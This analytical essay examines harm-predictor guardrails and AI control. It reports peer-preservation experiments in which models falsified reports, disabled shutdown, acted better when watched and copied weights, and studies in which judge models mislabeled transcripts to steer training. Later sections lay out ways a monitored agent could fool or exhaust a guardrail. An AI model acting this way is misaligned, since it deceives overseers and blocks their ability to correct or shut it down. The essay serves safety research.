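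Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed this test in 10 of 30 runs, without any selection among agents. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates just after it has already cooperated, when the earlier cooperation raises its reward, so it overestimates what cooperating is worth now. These failures occurred only under a particular starting condition; otherwise the agents always learned to defect.

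Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the models through separate copies of the environment. When one model sacrifices accuracy to make its environment more predictable, the next model there benefits instead. Context swapping reduced steering to nearly the level seen without selection, except in small populations with very frequent copying, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

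Context swapping did not work in a third experiment, a simulated news service in which the articles shown change readers' interests and affect which readers return. The only form of selection was copying the more accurate networks every ten steps. This made the recommenders accurate sooner but also changed the audience faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those trained with selection caused more change only when accuracy was above 60 percent, which suggests that less accurate models could not exploit their influence on the audience.

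These 2020 experiments used tiny networks in environments designed to make steering possible, and there appear to be no direct replications with modern language models. They are good evidence that selection can bring out steering that the training rule does not reward, but they give no estimate of how strongly this would affect a large harm predictor.

### When harm makes a model look accurate

Another problem with selecting models by their accuracy in use is that a model can look accurate because of the harm it does. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumor's growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predictions, who have slow-growing tumors.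 But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited, and their early deaths match the model's predictions.

Suppose the two groups are equally large and that, with treatment, 60 percent of the slow-tumor group and 40 percent of the fast-tumor group survive. Without treatment, survival in the fast-tumor group falls to 20 percent. A common measure of a model's accuracy is the AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. After the hospital adopts the model, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, while overall survival falls from 50 to 40 percent.

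Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a model that splits patients into two groups by one yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated all its patients alike. They prove that the model's AUC never falls if the treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for the group with the better outlook. This policy is harmful if the hospital used to treat everyone. In simulations, they also found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

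A guardrail that works well can produce the reverse pattern. Suppose half of all proposals are patches with a risk of 0.3 and half are restarts with a risk of 0.05. Without a guardrail, an honest predictor has an AUC of 0.72. Once the guardrail blocks the patches, only restarts cause interruptions, and the AUC in a log of all proposals falls to 0.24. Developers who judged the predictor by this log would discard it, even though interruptions had dropped from 17.5 to 2.5 percent of proposals.

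Checking calibration instead of the AUC would reveal the cancer model's error, since it predicted 40 percent survival for patients of whom only 20 percent now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated on the historical data stays calibrated in use only if, for every group of patients, either the treatment stays the same or the treatment has no effect. By the same reasoning, if a guardrail's estimates match the harm in a log that includes blocked actions, its vetoes have prevented no harm.

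Retraining can hide the damage. A new cancer model would learn that 20 percent of patients with fast-growing tumors survive, and would be calibrated again. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. If a model excludes stem-cell transplant patients from ECMO because few of them survive, the hospital will not notice when better machines could save more of them. A guardrail that blocks a type of patch could likewise miss the release of a safer version.

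### The price of finding out

Developers can avoid all feedback from deployment by training only on fixed data, as LawZero proposes. The predictor then cannot learn from its own mistakes until someone assembles a new dataset. Fixed data can also be selectively labeled, since engineers did not install patches they distrusted, so the data lacks outcomes for those patches.

Running a random sample of the blocked actions would supply the missing outcomes. Suppose the company receives 10,000 proposals. The guardrail passes 9,000 of them, with an average risk of 0.01, and blocks 1,000, with an average risk of 0.3. The scaffold runs ten of the blocked actions, chosen at random, and counts each result 100 times to represent the rest. In expectation, every action gets the score it would have had if the company had run it, so a false report no longer improves the guardrail's score. The company must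 accept about three additional interruptions, and the results are noisy because each interruption in the sample counts as 100. This may be acceptable when the interruptions are brief outages, but no company can run a random sample of actions that might destroy its data.

Differences between decision-makers can serve as a milder form of randomization. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with lenient judges' cases, where few outcomes are missing, and test which of the released defendants a model would have detained. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one decision-maker might have accepted a person whom another rejected. A company could randomly assign proposals to engineers who differ in how readily they overrule a veto. Actions that every engineer rejects would still have no recorded outcome.

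Valdrighi and colleagues put a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each missing outcome and train the model to minimize a worst-case loss based on those bounds. After one round of retraining, the resulting error is at most proportional to the share of cases with missing outcomes multiplied by the average width of their bounds. In a lending simulation, the results were close to those of training with every outcome. The method requires reliable bounds, and for a new type of action the only safe bounds may be 0 and 1.

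Simulation would do less harm: the company could try blocked patches on a copy of its servers and train the predictor on the results. But the predictor would learn what happens on the copy, which may differ from what happens on the real servers. If the copy is never busy, a patch that fails mainly under heavy load will look safe.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, take a different approach with the counterfactual oracle. Now and then, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone and shuts out any influence it could have. An automatic process later compares the hidden answer with what happened. They call this an erasure event. The oracle's reward is

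R = I × S(F, o),

where o is its answer, F is the quantity it has to predict, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise. Answers that people read earn nothing, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 percent of its original value plus 60 percent of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the oracle learns to predict 6, but publishing this raises the profit to 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have remained correct after publication. The oracle's error fell to zero in erasure events and stayed above zero when people saw the predictions. The oracle therefore predicts accurately what happens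 when nobody sees its forecast, which may differ from what happens when people do.

For a guardrail, this difference is an advantage, because the company wants to know what an action would do if it were not vetoed. But if the scaffold blocks the action during an erasure event, there is no outcome to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle's answer about a medical treatment is useful only if people test the treatment when an erasure occurs. Likewise, the scaffold would have to run the action unchecked during an erasure, so the counterfactual oracle would cause as much harm as random execution.

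They also warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, since the first may predict the second's answer. A guardrail checks a long series of actions, so this problem would arise constantly. As with the proposal to switch off the backups, the predictor could give a low estimate because it predicted that a later check would prevent the harm. To avoid this, the scaffold would have to suspend the later checks too, which would make each erasure more dangerous.

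*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model. No one has to carry out a dangerous action, but the answer is only as good as that model, as with an interventional query.

For the 10,000 proposals in the example, the main options compare as follows. The erasure rate is 1 percent.

| Method | Results available for training | Expected additional interruptions | Main weakness |
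|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data only | 0 | 0 | Knowledge becomes outdated |
| Random execution of 1% of vetoed actions | 9,010 | 3 | Unacceptable for irreversible harm |
| Simulation of vetoed actions | 10,000, of which 1,000 are simulated | 0 | The copy may differ from the real servers |
| Counterfactual oracle | 100 | 3 | Few results, and the same danger as random execution |

The counterfactual oracle discards the results of 8,910 ordinary approvals so that its score cannot depend on how an engineer reacted to the number. Random execution does not guarantee this.

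### Adding results to the next dataset

LawZero allows deployment results to be added to a later dataset. This does not reward the earlier predictor for steering those results, because its training is over and did not favor predictors that would influence the next dataset.

However, the record of a blocked patch should state that the guardrail blocked it and that the patch's effect is unknown. If the dataset recorded only that the service was not interrupted, dangerous patches would look safe. The record should also label the earlier predictor's 0.3 as that predictor's estimate. The new predictor already has the data behind the estimate, so if the number were counted as independent evidence, an early mistake could reinforce itself from one generation of predictors to the next.

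Even with perfect records, guardrails correct underestimates of risk more easily than overestimates. When a predictor underestimates a risk, the company runs the action and sees the harm. When it overestimates a risk, the guardrail blocks the action and nobody learns that the estimate was too high. The patch in the earlier example has an estimated risk of 0.3, the average of two equally probable theories that put it at 0.55 and 0.05. If the 0.05 theory is right, three installations would probably pass without an interruption, which would bring the average just below the threshold of 0.1. But the guardrail vetoes every installation, so the estimate stays at 0.3.

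Rodemann and colleagues find a general trade-off of this kind between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. One proposal for medical AI, in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, is to give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, which leaves less data to learn from. The loss would be large for a guardrail that checks every action, because it influences all the outcomes in its own logs.

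### Choosing between successive predictors

Developers can reintroduce deployment outcomes as a signal without changing the training code, for example by deploying one predictor this year and another the next, then keeping whichever had the better record. In the introduction to their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues rule out letting deployment outcomes influence the selection of future predictors. Their formal requirement is narrower, since it applies within a training process and does not cover replacing one finished predictor with another. A team could satisfy it in every run and still select predictors for their consequences across runs, much as population-based training did in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

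The choice can reward steering without appearing to. If the team measures accuracy only on the actions that went ahead, the predictor that blocks all the 0.05 patches will again seem almost three times as good as the honest one.

The damage from this selection depends on how rare the selected behavior is and how often developers select. If each run has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous predictor, choosing the best of ten independent runs raises the chance to at most ten in a million. Starting every run from random weights, as LawZero intends, keeps the effects of selection from accumulating inside the network. They can still accumulate if each generation starts from the weights of the last winner, or if developers carry over the training settings that produced it. If elaborate deception is very rare among possible predictors, as LawZero argues, choosing among a few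 independent runs is unlikely to select it. A simple bias, such as adding 0.05 to every estimate, is a greater concern because many imperfect networks will have one and a single comparison may be enough to select it.

Developers can compare predictors on held-out records that none of the candidates influenced. Logs from an earlier guardrail are less suitable because they lack the outcomes of blocked actions, a problem D'Amour's lending example illustrates. The logs contain the outcomes of actions that a stricter predictor would newly block, but not of actions that a more lenient one would newly allow. If a more lenient predictor would allow 200 new actions, it could cause anywhere from 0 to 200 additional interruptions. A randomized trial of two live systems can narrow that range, because developers can observe the outcomes of some actions that one system allows and the other would have blocked.

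Medical researchers would go further and judge a model by its results. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give some caregivers access to a model, withhold it from others, and compare how the two groups' patients do. Such a trial is the best way to learn whether a guardrail prevents harm, and a company would be reckless to ignore the findings. But if developers use those findings to pick the next predictor, they select it for its consequences, which LawZero's design forbids.

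The conflict is smaller if the company uses field results to adjust the threshold, the default action and the limit on retries, all of which people can inspect. When the results show that an estimate was wrong, developers can add the evidence to the next dataset and retrain. They will sometimes have to withdraw a predictor because it did harm, and each withdrawal introduces a small amount of selection. LawZero's requirement would be stronger if it covered these decisions, for example by making developers record each predictor they reject and why.

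## Whether goals can arise without being rewarded

Consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. This removes one reason for goals to appear, but there may be others, so a predictor could still develop goals even if developers keep every result of deployment out of training. If a predictor has the goal of getting a patch installed and therefore reports a 0.3 risk as 0.05, it is dangerous even if nobody rewarded it for having that goal.

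### Where an unrewarded goal could come from

Unrewarded goals could come from a learned inner optimizer, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes. Training keeps whatever computation scores well. For hard problems, that may be a search through possible answers or plans, guided by an internal criterion. Because training scores only the outputs, this criterion can differ from the one the developers intended. In the worst case, the network understands that it is in training and gives the expected answers so that training will not change its goal.

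A network with the goal of getting the patch installed could answer every training question honestly and understate the risk only after deployment. Its training loss would match an honest network's, so training would neither reward the goal nor remove it.

A goal could also enter through the training target. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior is malign. Like LawZero's prior, it halves a theory's weight for every extra bit of length. Some very short programs describe simple universes where intelligent beings might eventually evolve. These beings could work out that people elsewhere base important decisions on the prior. They could then make their universe produce output that matches all the recorded data, followed by a false prediction when it matters most.

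The danger depends on how much weight such theories receive. If the honest theories give the patch a 0.3 probability of interrupting a service, and a malign theory with weight w gives it 0, the posterior probability is 0.3(1 − w), which is below the threshold of 0.1 only if w is more than 2/3. A malign theory that is ten bits longer than an equally accurate honest one has a weight of about 0.001 and barely changes the estimate. But a malign theory with an advantage of just over one bit would have slightly more than twice the combined weight of the honest theories, which is enough to get the patch approved.

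Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. They expect a broad prior to give little weight to the mechanisms that a difficult harmful plan requires. If a malicious agent did dominate the posterior, they argue, people could discover this by asking the predictor to explain the data. They also argue that the guardrail would become stricter, because it would expect the agent to cause harm. This last point holds when the theory predicts the agent's harmful acts, but it does not answer Christiano, because his strategists control the theory's predictions and would make it predict no harm.

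The third source is the search for explanations. The Explainer, the network that proposes latent statements for the predictor to evaluate, has to select which explanations of the data to consider because there are too many to list. Bengio and others have used generative flow networks (GFlowNets) for similar problems. A GFlowNet builds an explanation step by step, and training adjusts it until it produces each explanation with probability proportional to a score, such as the explanation's prior probability multiplied by how well it fits the data. It gets feedback only on the explanations it tries, so it has to explore well.

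Poor exploration can leave a blind spot. If the search never finds the theory that puts the patch's risk at 0.55, only the 0.05 theory is left and the guardrail approves the patch. Skilled exploration raises a different concern, because a network that plans its search chooses steps for their results. But the results it is searching for are better explanations, and the predictor still assigns each proposed statement its probability. Exploration is therefore more likely to cause blind spots than to produce goals about the outside world.

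### The argument from rarity

LawZero's main answer applies to any of these sources, because it concerns the errors a dangerous predictor would have to make, whatever causes them. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, explains it with the game of Go. Perhaps one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and a player has to find about 100 such moves. Random play would succeed with probability

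0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰.

Bengio measures agency as the logarithm of this number, here about 664 bits. A predictor that could manipulate people despite their resistance would need a high score, so such predictors should be an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors.

Even if dangerous predictors are rare among possible predictors, training could still produce one. Programs that win at Go are extremely rare among possible programs, but training finds them because it rewards winning. LawZero therefore also has to show that training is unlikely to favor the dangerous predictors.

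### The bound and its proof

Bengio and colleagues combine the two claims in a theorem. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail for a whole deployment would raise the posterior log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with releasing nothing. They also group predictors with nearly the same training loss into loss bands. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall, but they can err on different questions.

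The theorem uses two quantities:

- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's weights are still random.
- **C_bad** limits how much training can increase that fraction. If C_bad is 50, dangerous predictors are never more than 50 times as common within a band as they were before training.

At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. The proof adds up the probability over the loss bands:

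P(dangerous) = Σ P(band) × P(dangerous | band)  
≤ Σ P(band) × C_bad × R_shell  
= C_bad × R_shell

The last step works because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1.

For example, suppose that dangerous predictors initially make up one in a million predictors in a high-loss band and four in a million in a low-loss band, and that C_bad is 50. If 10 percent of training runs end in the high-loss band and 90 percent in the low-loss band, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most 0.1 × 0.00005 + 0.9 × 0.0002 = 0.000185. The theorem gives a slightly looser limit of 50 × 0.000004 = 0.0002.

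The proof is simple because most of the result follows directly from the assumptions. The bound is useful only if the product is well below 1, which the theorem does not establish. The bound also does not protect against Christiano's strategists if they dominate the posterior, because the posterior would then assign their plan a low probability of harm.

A weaker result does not depend on C_bad being small. As training brings the predictor closer to the posterior, the guardrail behaves more like one that uses the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that such a guardrail is safe enough. The theorem is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that training produces before they match the posterior.

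### Ten thousand errors from one flaw

Bengio and colleagues illustrate how small R_shell could be with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of many users who were well at the start. They imagine 100 users, each with 100 conversational turns at which the guardrail must wrongly judge a harmful response to be safe. If 1 percent of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is

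0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

They call the 1 percent figure illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume the errors are independent. R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors.

The assumption that errors are independent matters a great deal. Suppose 1 percent of predictors share a blind spot, such as treating any gradual change in a user's mood as harmless, and it causes all 10,000 errors, while the other 99 percent make none of them. Each error still occurs in 1 percent of predictors, as before, but now 1 in 100 predictors makes all of them. Even a blind spot in only one predictor in a billion would produce all 10,000 errors far more often than independent errors would. A predictor with the blind spot would count as dangerous even without a goal, because the definition of "dangerous" depends only on what happens.

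Bengio and colleagues expect broad errors like this to raise a predictor's loss, which would move the predictor into a different band. They also require training to give questions about harm a minimum share of the weight. Both points help against large blind spots, but a narrow blind spot may hardly affect the average loss.

A guardrail can fail even more simply, because the monitored agent may do all the planning and the predictor only has to approve the agent's proposals. An untrained network that answers 0.5 to every question would block everything under a plain threshold of 0.1. But under the 2026 log-odds rule it would approve everything, because it predicts the same risk with and without a release. Such predictors could be common in high-loss bands, and R_shell is the fraction in the worst band. The argument is more plausible for bands of accurate predictors.

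### How the errors have to line up

An appendix to the 2026 paper treats each loss band separately and replaces the two factors with four terms. Within a band, the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor is at most

e^(L + D + M − S).

| Term | What it measures | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| L, localization | How well features that training responds to, such as gradients, happen to single out dangerous predictors | Raises it |
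| D, distortion | How much random initialization favors dangerous predictors, compared with a neutral choice from the same band | Raises it |
| M, multiplicity | The logarithm of the number of error patterns that could produce the harm | Raises it |
| S, sparsity | How unlikely errors are to form any one of those patterns | Lowers it |

Bengio and colleagues calculate S for an idealized case in which a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with roughly one dimension per question. If 10,000 of a million dimensions matter for the harm, they account for 1 percent of the squared error on average. If the harm required 2 percent, S would be about 1,957, and without the other terms the bound would be about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

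S is large, but the other terms may be too. Bengio and colleagues expect L and M to grow with the number of harm-relevant dimensions, here 10,000. If L, D and M together came to a fifth of that number, or 2,000, they would cancel S and make the bound useless. If the harm instead required 50 percent of the squared error, S would be about 807,000, and the other terms would hardly matter. The argument's strength therefore depends on how much of a predictor's error must fall on harm-relevant questions, and the paper does not establish this for any specific harm.

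Training also corrects some errors strongly and barely penalizes others, so real errors do not point in random directions. Suppose one training question in 100,000 is about a certain type of patch, and the predictor always answers 0.05 on these questions where the posterior gives 0.3. With a logarithmic objective, each wrong answer adds about 0.32 to the loss on that question, but the average loss rises by only about 0.000003. Many predictors with nearly the same loss could have this flaw.

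Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that S can collapse if harmful errors lie along such "flat" directions. They reply that their argument requires the training objective to penalize harmful errors noticeably and those errors not to line up with the flattest directions, but errors need not be equally likely in every direction. If the objective penalizes harmful errors heavily, dangerous predictors should be even rarer than in the idealized case.

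### Testing numbers that nobody can calculate

Bengio and colleagues concede that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be calculated directly in practice. For an accurate predictor, R_shell refers to random, untrained networks that happen to be just as accurate. Such networks are so rare that developers could not collect a sample by generating networks at random.

They propose a test of the claim that R_shell is small. Developers would train many networks from independent random starts, group them into narrow bands of loss, and search each band for dangerous predictors. Finding many in one band would refute the claim. Finding none would prove much less. If 300 independent runs from a band contained no dangerous predictor, developers could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 percent. That would be useful evidence against the shared blind spot, but 1 percent is still far above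 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

In a second test, developers would compare networks with the same loss and check whether gradients or other features of training predict which ones fail a simplified safety test. If they do, training could be concentrating on dangerous predictors by accident. Bengio and colleagues suggest that adding controlled noise to training might reduce this concentration, but they say the effect needs more study.

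### What a network knows but does not report

A hidden goal would be less worrying if people could extract everything the predictor had learned. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of doing this "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, in 2021. A network might represent the fact that a patch will interrupt a service but output what a human engineer would say. If its training never includes cases where the engineer's answer differs from what the network represents, nothing forces the network to output what it represents.

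LawZero's partial solution is the Explainer, which must put the latent statements it relies on into words. Training penalizes an explanation that does not support its conclusion. If the predictor predicted that a malicious insider would exploit the patch, and could express this in language, some of the sampled explanations should mention the insider, and an auditor could see this.

Bengio also argues that a guardrail does not need a full solution. A predictor can answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and with enough data and computing power he expects its confident answers to be correct. It might still answer "unknown" when it has learned the correct answer, but the guardrail can block the action in that case. Future harm is rarely certain, so the predictor would instead judge whether the posterior probability of harm is below 0.1, which has a definite answer even when the harm is uncertain.

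This argument applies to a predictor that has enough data and computation and whose words keep their meaning. When an audience member asked Bengio what might prove hardest, he said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of latent statements might drift during training. He suggested tests that compare how the predictor and an ordinary language model use these statements.

Some knowledge may also never reach the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues accept that an inner optimizer in the predictor's weights could give coherent explanations while understating risks in safety decisions. They rely on the theorem to show that such a predictor is unlikely, so their answer to ELK depends on the claim that R_shell and C_bad are small.

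### Models that protect other models

Language models already show that an AI system can follow a goal nobody assigned it. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight leading models tasks that affected another AI agent, the "peer". In one task, the model scored the peer's work under a company policy of shutting down any agent whose score fell below a threshold. According to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the threshold was 80 for factual questions. The peer's true performance was below that, so an honest score would lead to a shutdown. The model's score determines what happens next, much as a harm predictor's output does.

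The researchers gave the models information about their past interactions with the peer but did not tell them to protect it. All eight models broke rules to protect themselves or the peer. They introduced errors into their reports, disabled shutdown mechanisms, behaved better when they expected monitoring, and copied model weights to other servers. They did this even for peers they recognized as uncooperative, but more often for cooperative ones, at rates of up to 99 percent. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the models worked out the relationship from documents they found while doing the task.

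*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, repeated the experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and type of peer. Each model saw a record that rated its past cooperation with the peer at 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. In most scenarios, models again protected the peer more when the rating was higher, but the size of the effect replicated less reliably. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up.

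The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI peer. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, and it fits better with Lu and Bengio's suggestion that the models are imitating people.

The replication did not test that explanation directly. It compared three stages of post-training in a small open model, OLMo-3-7B. The summed rates of the four kinds of misbehavior hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points. Over these stages, the model copied weights less often but more often behaved well only when monitored. The researchers could not test the model before post-training, when it had learned only to predict text, because it could not yet use the tools the tasks required. Peer preservation could therefore come from imitating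 people, from the first stage of post-training, or from both.

### Labels that change with their consequences

Peer preservation involves long tasks with many possible actions, so the cause of a false score is hard to isolate. A cleaner test keeps the question the same and changes only what will happen after each answer. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on language models that judge the behavior of other models.

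They used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instructions on ethical grounds. Some instructions involved experiments designed to distress AI models, and others involved surveillance of citizens. The judge had to decide whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". In the standard version, the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave this way. In the reversed version, developers would do this with transcripts labeled "compliant" instead. A third version mentioned no consequence.

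Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of 90 calls in the standard version, 16.7 percent in the reversed version and 27.8 percent when the prompt mentioned no consequence. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 percent of the time in the standard version and 3.3 percent in the reversed version. Some judges wrote in their reasoning that the model had refused and that an accurate label would train away good behavior, then chose the false label.

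When the researchers clarified that even an ethical refusal counted as non-compliance, Mythos Preview's rate of false labels fell to 6.7 percent, but 75.6 percent of its calls returned no valid label, mostly because the model declined to give one. When they instead kept the original instructions and added an explicit option to decline, some Claude models still gave false labels in up to 26.7 percent of calls. In a guardrail, a refusal is much safer than a false approval because the scaffold can treat it as a veto.

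Judges from other companies had much lower error rates in the standard version, from 1.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4 percent for Kimi K2.6. The researchers had chosen transcripts about values that matter to Claude models, so these rates do not show that the other judges are more reliable in general. The change within each Claude model is stronger evidence, because only the stated use of the label differed.

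### From today's monitors to a new predictor

These experiments are a serious warning for companies that use language models as guardrails. A model acting as a judge can identify the correct answer and still report a different one because of the consequences. If a guardrail built on such a model were biased against shutting down another AI system, it could overstate the risk of the shutdown and block it. Hiding the consequences from the model may not prevent this because, as Lynch and colleagues point out, a model can often infer from the rest of the prompt how people will use its answer.

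The results are less informative about whether goals can arise without any reward or imitation. All of these models learned from human writing, and their developers then trained them further to behave in certain ways. A Claude judge that protects another model's refusal may be applying values from that training to a job where it should only report what happened.

LawZero's long-term design avoids both influences by training a predictor from scratch on contextualized records. Its short-term plan is more exposed to them because fine-tuning an existing model could leave that model's earlier goals in place. The 2026 paper suggests testing whether fine-tuning a language model with the new objective makes it safer and better at reasoning.

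Developers could turn the earlier thought experiment about a rewired veto rule into a real test for both kinds of predictor. They would ask the predictor twice what the patch would do if installed, saying the first time that a high number in its answer will block the patch and the second time that a low number will. A change in the answer would be strong evidence that the predictor has a hidden goal about whether the patch is installed, but a predictor that recognized the test could have such a goal and still give the same answer both times.

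## Whether the monitored agent can steer the guardrail

A predictor with no goals of its own might still serve the goals of the agent it monitors, because the agent can choose among thousands of ways to word the proposals the predictor judges.

### Being fooled without having goals

A thermometer has no goals, but a child who wants to stay home from school can use one to fool their parents by holding it against a cup of hot tea. The thermometer accurately measures the temperature of its tip, and the parents conclude that the child has a fever and let them stay home.

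Suppose the monitored agent's misleading description of a patch leads the predictor to estimate a 0.05 probability that it will interrupt a service, instead of 0.3. The thought experiment with the rewired veto rule would not reveal this error, because the predictor would give the same estimate under either rule. The experiment can detect a predictor that adjusts its estimates to influence the veto, but a predictor that doesn't may still be easy to mislead.

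The two faults need different repairs, because better evidence about the patch corrects a fooled predictor but not one that already has the right probability and reports a different one.

An agent can also exploit a guardrail whose predictions are accurate. Suppose the guardrail checks every action on the company's servers, including the engineers' actions. The monitored agent gradually moves essential services onto software that only it can run. When the engineers try to shut the agent down, the predictor correctly estimates a 0.4 probability that this will interrupt a service, and the veto rule blocks the shutdown. To prevent this, the company's definition of harm has to cover the agent's earlier steps. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest a definition that would. It counts as harm any case where the system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut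 it down.

### Searching for the predictor's mistakes

An agent that can make many proposals does not need to understand the predictor. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes 1 percent of harmful proposals. If its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 harmful proposals passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If the errors are fully correlated, so that the guardrail passes either all 100 proposals or none, the probability stays at 1 percent. Resubmitting an identical proposal is a case of this kind, because the predictor gives the same answer to the same question. The agent therefore has to vary its proposals, and its chances depend on how much the variants differ in ways that affect the predictor:

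| Harmful proposals | Independent errors | Same verdict within each group of ten variants | Same verdict on all variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 1% |

Correlated errors make a first success less likely. But if the agent does succeed, it has found a method that works every time.

This kind of selection can occur even if the agent does not intend to cheat. Suppose every version of a plan has a true harm probability of 0.3, and the predictor's estimates vary independently around that value with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. Each version has about a 0.3 percent chance of being scored below the threshold of 0.1. With 100 versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 29 percent, and with 1,000 it is 97 percent. If developers reward an agent for completing tasks, and a veto leaves a task incomplete, training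 will favor proposals whose danger the predictor underestimates. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists as an open problem how to make sure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

Such a search also weakens LawZero's argument that dangerous predictors are rare. The probability in the mental-health example, 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, assumes that the chatbot gets one attempt at each of its 10,000 harmful responses. If it could try up to 1,000 versions of each, and every version had an independent 1 percent chance of passing, it would get all 10,000 responses approved with a probability of about 0.65. Because the chatbot would do the coordinating, scattered mistakes by the predictor would be enough, and nearly every imperfect network makes those.

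The chatbot would need about a million attempts, and the guardrail would veto 99 percent of them. A scaffold that limited retries or alerted an engineer after repeated vetoes would stop this, but not if the agent could search its own copy of the predictor for mistakes and submit only the proposals that passed.

### Lessons from strategic classification

Computer scientists study a similar problem called strategic classification. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) credits Hardt and colleagues with introducing it in 2016 as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The first player chooses a classifier. The others, who know the classifier, can spend effort or money to alter their features and get a favorable result. In the version that *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) describes,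 they change nothing if they would pass anyway or if the change would take more than it gained. They only want to pass, not to sabotage the classifier. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) gives the examples of spammers and students who manipulate their test scores.

Suppose an approval is worth $6 to the monitored agent, and each 0.01 reduction in the estimated risk costs $1 of computing time spent on rewording. The agent will lower an estimate by up to 0.06, so with a threshold of 0.1, patches with a true risk of almost 0.16 can be approved. The company can lower the threshold to 0.04 in response, so that only patches with a true risk below 0.1 can pass. But this penalizes agents that describe their patches honestly, because they can install only patches with a risk below 0.04.

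*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) recommends choosing the classifier that makes the fewest errors after people respond to it. It also studies a learner that has to improve its classifier over repeated rounds without information about how hard manipulation is for people. It measures success by Stackelberg regret, which is the learner's extra loss compared with the best fixed classifier, given how people would have responded to that classifier.

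Consequence-invariant training rules out applying this approach to the predictor, because developers would be selecting the predictor for how its deployed answers change the agent's behavior. They can still apply the approach to the threshold, as the company does in the example. The predictor can also treat the agent's wish for approval as a fact about the proposal and discount the agent's description accordingly.

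Some responses to a classifier are welcome. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees* mentions research on getting people to improve their qualifications instead of only appearing qualified. Similarly, an agent that lowers its estimated risk by adding a backup makes the patch safer, as the company wants.

### Many small steps

An agent can also cause harm through a series of actions that each pass the veto rule. Suppose the risk of harm starts at 0.1 percent, or log-odds of about −6.9, and each release adds 0.1 to the log-odds, an increase below the 2026 rule's threshold. After 50 releases, the log-odds are −1.9 and the risk is about 13 percent. After 100 releases, the risk is 96 percent.

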